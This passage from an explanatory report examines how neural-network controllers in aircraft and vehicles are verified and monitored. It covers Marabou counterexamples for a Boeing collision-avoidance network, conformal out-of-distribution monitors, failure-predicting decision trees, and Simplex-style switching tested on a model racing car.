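The researchers called the network flight-tested, but it differs from the planner described above. It controls only the aircraft's direction, has 64 neurons in each hidden layer instead of 256, and has to keep the aircraft 2,000 m from the intruder instead of 1,000 m. The 98% success rate may therefore not apply to it.

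Proving that a whole encounter stays safe is extremely difficult, so the researchers examined a single second. They placed the two aircraft exactly 2,000 m apart, flying at the same speed, and worked out which turns would bring them closer. With the intruder on the right, and with angles to the right counted as positive, the distance shrinks if

ω × (1 second) > ψ

where ω is the aircraft's turn rate and ψ is the intruder's heading minus the aircraft's own. Suppose both fly at 60 m/s and the intruder, directly to the right, is heading 1° further right. If the aircraft flies straight on, they move apart. If it turns 2° to the right, they close at about 1 m/s and the aircraft crosses the 2,000 m limit.

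The network can turn the aircraft by at most 3° in a second, so a violation is unavoidable when ψ is −3° or less and impossible when ψ is 3° or more. The researchers searched only between these values, where the correct turn would have prevented a violation. For every intruder direction they sampled from 0° to 180°, Marabou found an input that made the network cause a violation.

They also checked six scenarios in which the right response is fairly obvious:

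| Scenario | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Intruder approaching head-on | Turn |
| Intruder overtaking from behind | Turn |
| Intruder close alongside, same direction | Do not turn towards it |
| Intruder close alongside, opposite direction | Do not turn towards it |
| Intruder close and approaching from the right | Turn left |
| Intruder far away | Stay on course, with no strong turns |

Marabou found unexpected outputs in five of the six. The third appears to be the exception, because Cofer reports that the aircraft always turned away from a close intruder flying in the same direction.

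The researchers also tested slight changes to the inputs, like those sensor noise might cause. In one case, a change of 0.02 on the network's input scale, or about 3.6° for an angle, changed a strong left turn into a right turn. They warned that such a network could make an aircraft swing back and forth.

### Why the flights and the failures are compatible

Marabou shows that a dangerous input exists, but not how often an aircraft would encounter it. A network can succeed in 98% of random encounters and still have dangerous inputs in every scenario. The researchers suspected that training had rarely put the aircraft at the separation limit on a nearly parallel course, so the network had learned little about what to do there.

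Test flights are also unlikely to reach such states, because any responsible test has to maintain safety margins. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* describes recent staged encounters between two Cessnas, in which engineers had to keep such margins and strictly limit operations near the closest point.

The Marabou results concern single outputs, so they are less alarming than they may appear. A one-second wrong turn might take the aircraft a metre over the limit, and the network could correct it in the next second. The plan selector could also reject a route that contained the error. But the results do mean that the flights are not evidence that the network itself is safe.

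### How far the safety claim holds

Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* says that the team used runtime assurance in the flight demonstration to "guarantee" the absence of unintended behaviours. His later *So You Want to Put a Neural Network on an Airplane…* (2024) says that the network may still contain unintended behaviour, but the architecture ensures that it does not affect safety. This later claim is easier to reconcile with the Marabou results, but it depends on the assurance software's assumptions about the intruder, the data and the backup plan.

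Boeing's planner assumes that the intruder will hold its course and speed whatever the aircraft does. If an intruder flying at 60 m/s changes course by 10°, it will be more than 1,000 m from its predicted position after 100 seconds, enough to eliminate the separation distance used in Boeing's training. If the assurance software also predicts a straight path, it will approve the planner's bad route. Replanning helps only if enough time remains. The software could allow for every turn the intruder might make, but over 400 seconds the intruder could be almost anywhere within 24 km, so the software would reject almost every route.

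The position data must also be accurate, and both planners and the assurance software appear to rely on the same broadcasts from the intruder. An error in those broadcasts could make both routes look safe, and a system with no other sensor would not detect an aircraft that broadcasts nothing. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues studied how such errors affect a different Boeing network from the program, which decides whether to abandon a landing. They took 50 simulated situations that led to a collision and altered one input at a time. Errors in the intruder's speed could change the decision in three situations, while errors in each of the other seven inputs could change it in only one. These counts are too small to establish much about speed, but they show that one faulty measurement can change the decision.

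The last assumption is that the backup route is safe. Cofer's selector can choose only the network's route or the backup route, so it has no safe option if both would bring the aircraft too close together. Balachandran, Bajaj and colleagues avoid much of this problem in a NASA design where a formally verified algorithm generates the manoeuvres and the network only chooses among them. Every manoeuvre resolves the conflict under general assumptions about how aircraft move, so a poor choice may cause a longer detour but still resolves the conflict. The team had tested the design only in preliminary simulations.

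## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and deciding when to switch

In both Collins designs, the safety components took their key measurements from sources outside the neural network, such as GPS or position broadcasts. A vehicle that detects obstacles only through a neural network has no such source. It needs a warning when the network's input is unlike the training data, because the output may then be badly wrong. Researchers at Vanderbilt University built a monitor to give that warning. Another Vanderbilt team developed a rule for switching controllers and tested it on a model racing car.

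### Scoring how strange an input is

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes the monitor, which uses inductive conformal anomaly detection. Before deployment, engineers divide their data into two parts. They train a model on one part to score how strange an input is, then use it to score the other part, the calibration set, which contains ordinary inputs the model did not train on. In operation, the monitor scores each new input and calculates the fraction of calibration scores that are at least as high. This fraction is the p-value, and a low p-value means the input is strange.

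Cai and Koutsoukos tried two scoring models. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It rebuilds familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, so the score is the squared difference between the original and the copy. Deep support vector data description (SVDD) trains a network to map all its training images close to a single point, and the score is an image's squared distance from that point.

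Suppose 19 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new image's score. The standard formula also counts the new image, so p = 20/1000 = 0.02. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so there is a 2% chance of a p-value of 0.02 or lower.

Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the extra one, which barely changes p here (19/999 is 0.019). But when no calibration score is as high as the new one, p is zero, and the next step divides by a power of p. With the 127 calibration images in one of their tests, that would happen for about one familiar image in 128.

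### Combining p-values into an alarm

A camera that takes 20 images a second would produce a p-value of 0.02 or less about every 2.5 seconds on a perfectly familiar road. The monitor therefore needs a run of low values before it raises an alarm. It keeps a running product, much like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the p-values will be low. Each p-value multiplies the capital by

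ε × p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.02 gives about 3.5, and five such inputs multiply to about 550. An ordinary p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71, so ordinary inputs tend to shrink the capital. Cai and Koutsoukos avoid choosing ε by averaging the product over all its values.

When the inputs are familiar and the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor averages exactly 1, so the gambler can get rich only by luck. Mathematicians call the running product a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) gives the example of an alarm set at 100, for which the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. In the illustration, the fourth strange input would trigger that alarm by raising the capital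 to about 156.

A long run of ordinary inputs makes the monitor slower to raise an alarm, though. If 20 inputs with p-values of 0.5 came first, the capital would fall to about 0.001, and it would need ten strange inputs instead of four to reach the alarm level. The software in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) includes a version that combines bets with different starting times. That version is more sensitive to late changes and keeps the bound on false alarms.

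### Why video strains the guarantee

The bound requires the calibration images and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change how probable the sequence is. Independent images from one source are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames are not. For example, when a car passes an unusual but harmless sign, the sign appears in many frames in a row. Five frames span a quarter of a second. If they were independent, all five would have p-values of 0.02 or less by chance about three times in a billion. If they are nearly identical, the chance is closer to 2 in 100.

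Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a product over a whole drive would keep growing even on familiar inputs. Their SVDD version therefore uses only a short window of 5, 10 or 20 frames. They treat the frames in a window as exchangeable because they differ mainly by random noise. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bound also requires the frames to be exchangeable with the calibration images, and five copies of one odd frame are exchangeable only with each other.

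The VAE version has a similar weakness. It generates several slightly different copies of one image and multiplies their factors together. If a familiar image is among the oddest 2%, ten copies may all have p-values near 0.02, and with ε = 0.5 the product of their factors would be about 300,000.

Using a window also weakens the guarantee. With ideal data and a threshold of 100, each window has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, but an hour of driving at 20 frames a second contains 72,000 windows, so the bound allows an average of up to 720 of them to exceed the threshold. Cai and Koutsoukos chose their thresholds by searching for values that kept the average detection delay under 25 frames, rather than deriving them from the bound, so the evidence for a low false-alarm rate comes from their experiments.

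Later researchers have worked on the time-dependence problem. *CODiT* (2022) scores a whole window of frames as one example, using a model that has learned how such windows normally change over time. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), part of the newest theory, still typically assumes independent observations. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines the value of the exchangeability assumption when the scores come from the learner being monitored.

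Even where the bound holds, it covers only false alarms. If engineers replaced the strangeness score with a random number, the p-values would be spread evenly for every input, so the monitor would satisfy the bound but could not tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The bound also does not cover errors in the LEC's output, because the monitor never checks that output.

### What the monitor detected

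The main test was a simulated car approaching a stopped one at 90–100 km/h. One network estimated the distance from camera images and another controlled the brakes. The distance network and the monitor were trained on images with a rain setting of 0 to 20, and the researchers counted rain above 20 as unfamiliar. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 of the 200 test runs and gradually rose above it in the other 92.

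| | VAE | SVDD |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 108 familiar runs | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Missed detections in 92 unfamiliar runs | 0 | 0 |
| Average delay, in frames | 17.6–19.8 | 12.0–20.9 |
| Average delay, in seconds | 0.9–1.0 | 0.6–1.0 |
| Typical computing time per image | 19–75 ms | 2.2 ms |

The ranges cover six settings for each method. The results are good, but they come from very little driving. The familiar run that Cai and Koutsoukos illustrate lasts seven seconds. If the others were about as long, the 108 runs total less than 13 minutes. Even no false alarms in that time would show only, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below about one every four minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos also appear to have tuned the thresholds on the same runs.

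A car still travelling at 90 km/h covers about 23 m during the 0.9 s delay. The researchers ended each run at the alarm, so the test does not show whether a fallback controller could have stopped the car in time. The VAE with 20 copies per image was also too slow, because it needed 75 ms and a new image arrived every 50 ms.

In a second test, painted lines on the road misled a network that steered a simulated car. The monitor detected the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69, so the other 36 alarms were unnecessary for safety. Cai and Koutsoukos do not report how many false alarms the monitor raised on unpainted roads, so the perfect detection rate is hard to interpret.

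Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes one way to reduce unnecessary alarms. The monitor multiplies the reconstruction error by a map of the parts of the image that most affect the LEC's output, so that irrelevant details count for less. Koutsoukos also reports a harder test on Boeing's airport images, in which models trained on aircraft and ground vehicles had to recognise people as unfamiliar. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, meaning the monitor would rank a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one about 85% of the time. This is well above chance but far from the nearly perfect results in simulated rain.

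### Learning to predict failure

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, funded by Assured Autonomy, trained a monitor to predict failures rather than detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) ran 500 simulations of Boeing's taxiing network, varying the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting position. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.

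For each moment in each simulation, the team recorded the conditions and whether the aircraft met the requirement during a period starting five time steps later. The delay was meant to leave time to act on a warning. They then trained a decision tree, which is a series of simple tests, to predict the outcome from the conditions. The tree used neither the camera images nor the network's output, since both may be unreliable just when the monitor is needed. The team weighted the training so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous situations, even though this meant more false alarms.

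The first tree raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow disrupted the network's estimates. But the aircraft still ran off the runway in many simulations, near markers where long skid marks hid the centreline. Torfah and colleagues then added skid marks to the monitor's inputs. The new monitor raised an alarm after ten time steps on the marks, and a simple controller standing in for a human pilot steered the aircraft back to the centre. They do not give false-alarm or miss rates for either monitor.

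The skid marks show how important it is to choose the right conditions to record. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same system, removed an artificial tyre mark from its tests because the mark had almost no effect.

A failure predictor can ignore harmless unfamiliar inputs and catch familiar conditions in which the network performs badly. But it requires examples of failure, a realistic simulator and sensors that can measure the relevant conditions. It is also specific to one version of the network. In the earlier project, the Berkeley researchers removed the effect of shadows by retraining the network on afternoon images, so a monitor trained to treat clear afternoons as risky would then raise needless alarms. A novelty detector can be trained without examples of failure and may flag a problem that nobody thought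 to simulate.

Two of the Berkeley researchers, Torfah and Seshia, have since helped extend the idea to vehicles with several learned controllers. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the monitor picks the controller least likely to break the safety rules in the current conditions, and switches to a fail-safe if none can be trusted. The team proved a limit on the *regret*, which is the chance of a violation under the monitor's choice minus the chance under the best available choice. If the best controller breaks the rules 3% of the time and the regret is 2 percentage points, the monitor's choice breaks them 5% of the time.

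The proof assumes that each controller's risk follows a logistic regression model. In its simplest form, this model can only predict a risk that only rises or only falls as the day goes on, so it cannot represent a controller that is dangerous at dawn and dusk but safe at noon. In two simulated driving scenarios, the method was safer and performed better than methods that ignored the conditions.

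### Switching by real-time reachability

An input monitor is meant to catch perception errors, such as the distance estimate that was off by almost 11 m and led to a crash in one of the rainy braking runs. A Simplex switch is meant to catch bad commands, and it can predict a command's outcome directly when the position data are accurate.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested such a switch on the F1/10, a racing car one-tenth the size of a real one. They acknowledge funding from DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, under the same contract number that Cai and Koutsoukos cite. Twenty times a second, the software does the following:

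1. It takes the advanced controller's current command and assumes that the car will hold it for one second.
2. It computes the reachable set as a chain of boxes that together contain every position the car could occupy, according to a mathematical model of its motion.
3. It checks whether any box overlaps a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car.
4. If enough of its 25 ms time budget remains, it repeats the calculation with time steps half as long. The boxes then fit more tightly, which can clear a command that the rougher calculation had rejected.
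5. If the last calculation still finds an overlap, the fallback controller takes over. The advanced controller regains control once its commands have been safe for 1.5 seconds.

The team chose the one-second horizon by measuring how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. Using this horizon makes the rule easier to apply than the basic Simplex rule, because nobody has to compute a recoverable set. But the rule is also weaker, and the proof covers only the reachable-set calculation, not the whole system. A command that causes no collision within a second may still lead to a state from which the fallback controller cannot escape, and Musau and colleagues say this can happen in their system.

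### Collisions and computing time

The researchers tested three advanced controllers in simulation: one that followed the centre of the track, one that steered towards the largest gap, and a neural network that steered from camera images. The fallback was a slower version of the gap-following controller, limited to 0.3 m/s, which stopped if an obstacle came within half a metre. They had not verified it. Each controller drove five one-minute runs in each of 12 combinations of speed, traffic and obstacles. Their collision percentages convert to the following counts:

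| Advanced controller | Runs with collisions, no switch | Runs with collisions, with switch |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-following | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap-following | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The switch prevented most of the network's collisions but made the gap-following controller worse. With the switch, that controller had ten collisions, all at the lowest speed, 0.5 m/s, in two combinations that had produced none without it. Musau and colleagues do not explain the result. The other cars also drove at 0.5 m/s, so one may have hit the controller's car from behind while the slower fallback was driving it. Whatever the cause, switching to the fallback is not always safer than leaving the advanced controller in control.

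In later simulations, the team eliminated all collisions by predicting much further ahead, but the fallback controller then drove far more of the time. Uncertainty about the car also increased use of the fallback controller. The neural network was in control 80% of the time with an exact model and exact position data, 45% when the model's parameters could be off by 30%, and under 2% with a realistic position estimate and parameters that could be off by 45%.

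The calculation was fast enough for the car's small onboard computer, where it averaged about 10 ms and exceeded the 25 ms budget in at most 0.03% of checks. The narrow test track accounted for some of this speed, because each calculation stops once it finds an overlap. On a laptop running the simulator, 2.6–2.8% of checks exceeded the budget. The team used ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee that tasks finish on time, and measured the longest delay they observed instead of proving the upper limit that a Simplex safety proof needs.

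### Checking the fallback's plan

Musau and colleagues check the advanced controller's command and assume the fallback can handle what follows. By contrast, the Black-Box Simplex design by Mehmood and colleagues accepts a command only if the fallback also supplies a plan for what to do next and that plan passes a check that it will keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. If no new plan passes in time, the vehicle follows the last one that did, so engineers don't have to verify either controller in advance.

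The proof requires a safe plan at the start, a correct checker and an accurate model of the vehicle. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, two aircraft collided when neural networks handled collision avoidance alone. With Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and the required distance was 1,500. The National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded this work. DARPA does not appear in the acknowledgements.

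*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also gives Simplex a central role, in vehicles that use foundation models such as large models that interpret both images and text. It proposes that these models help with perception and planning but never control the vehicle directly. Perception components would report "unknown" when their operating assumptions fail, and a Simplex layer would be ready to take over. Taylor Johnson, a co-author of the racing-car study, also contributed to this proposal. It calls for a verified fallback controller, which the racing-car team had left for future work.
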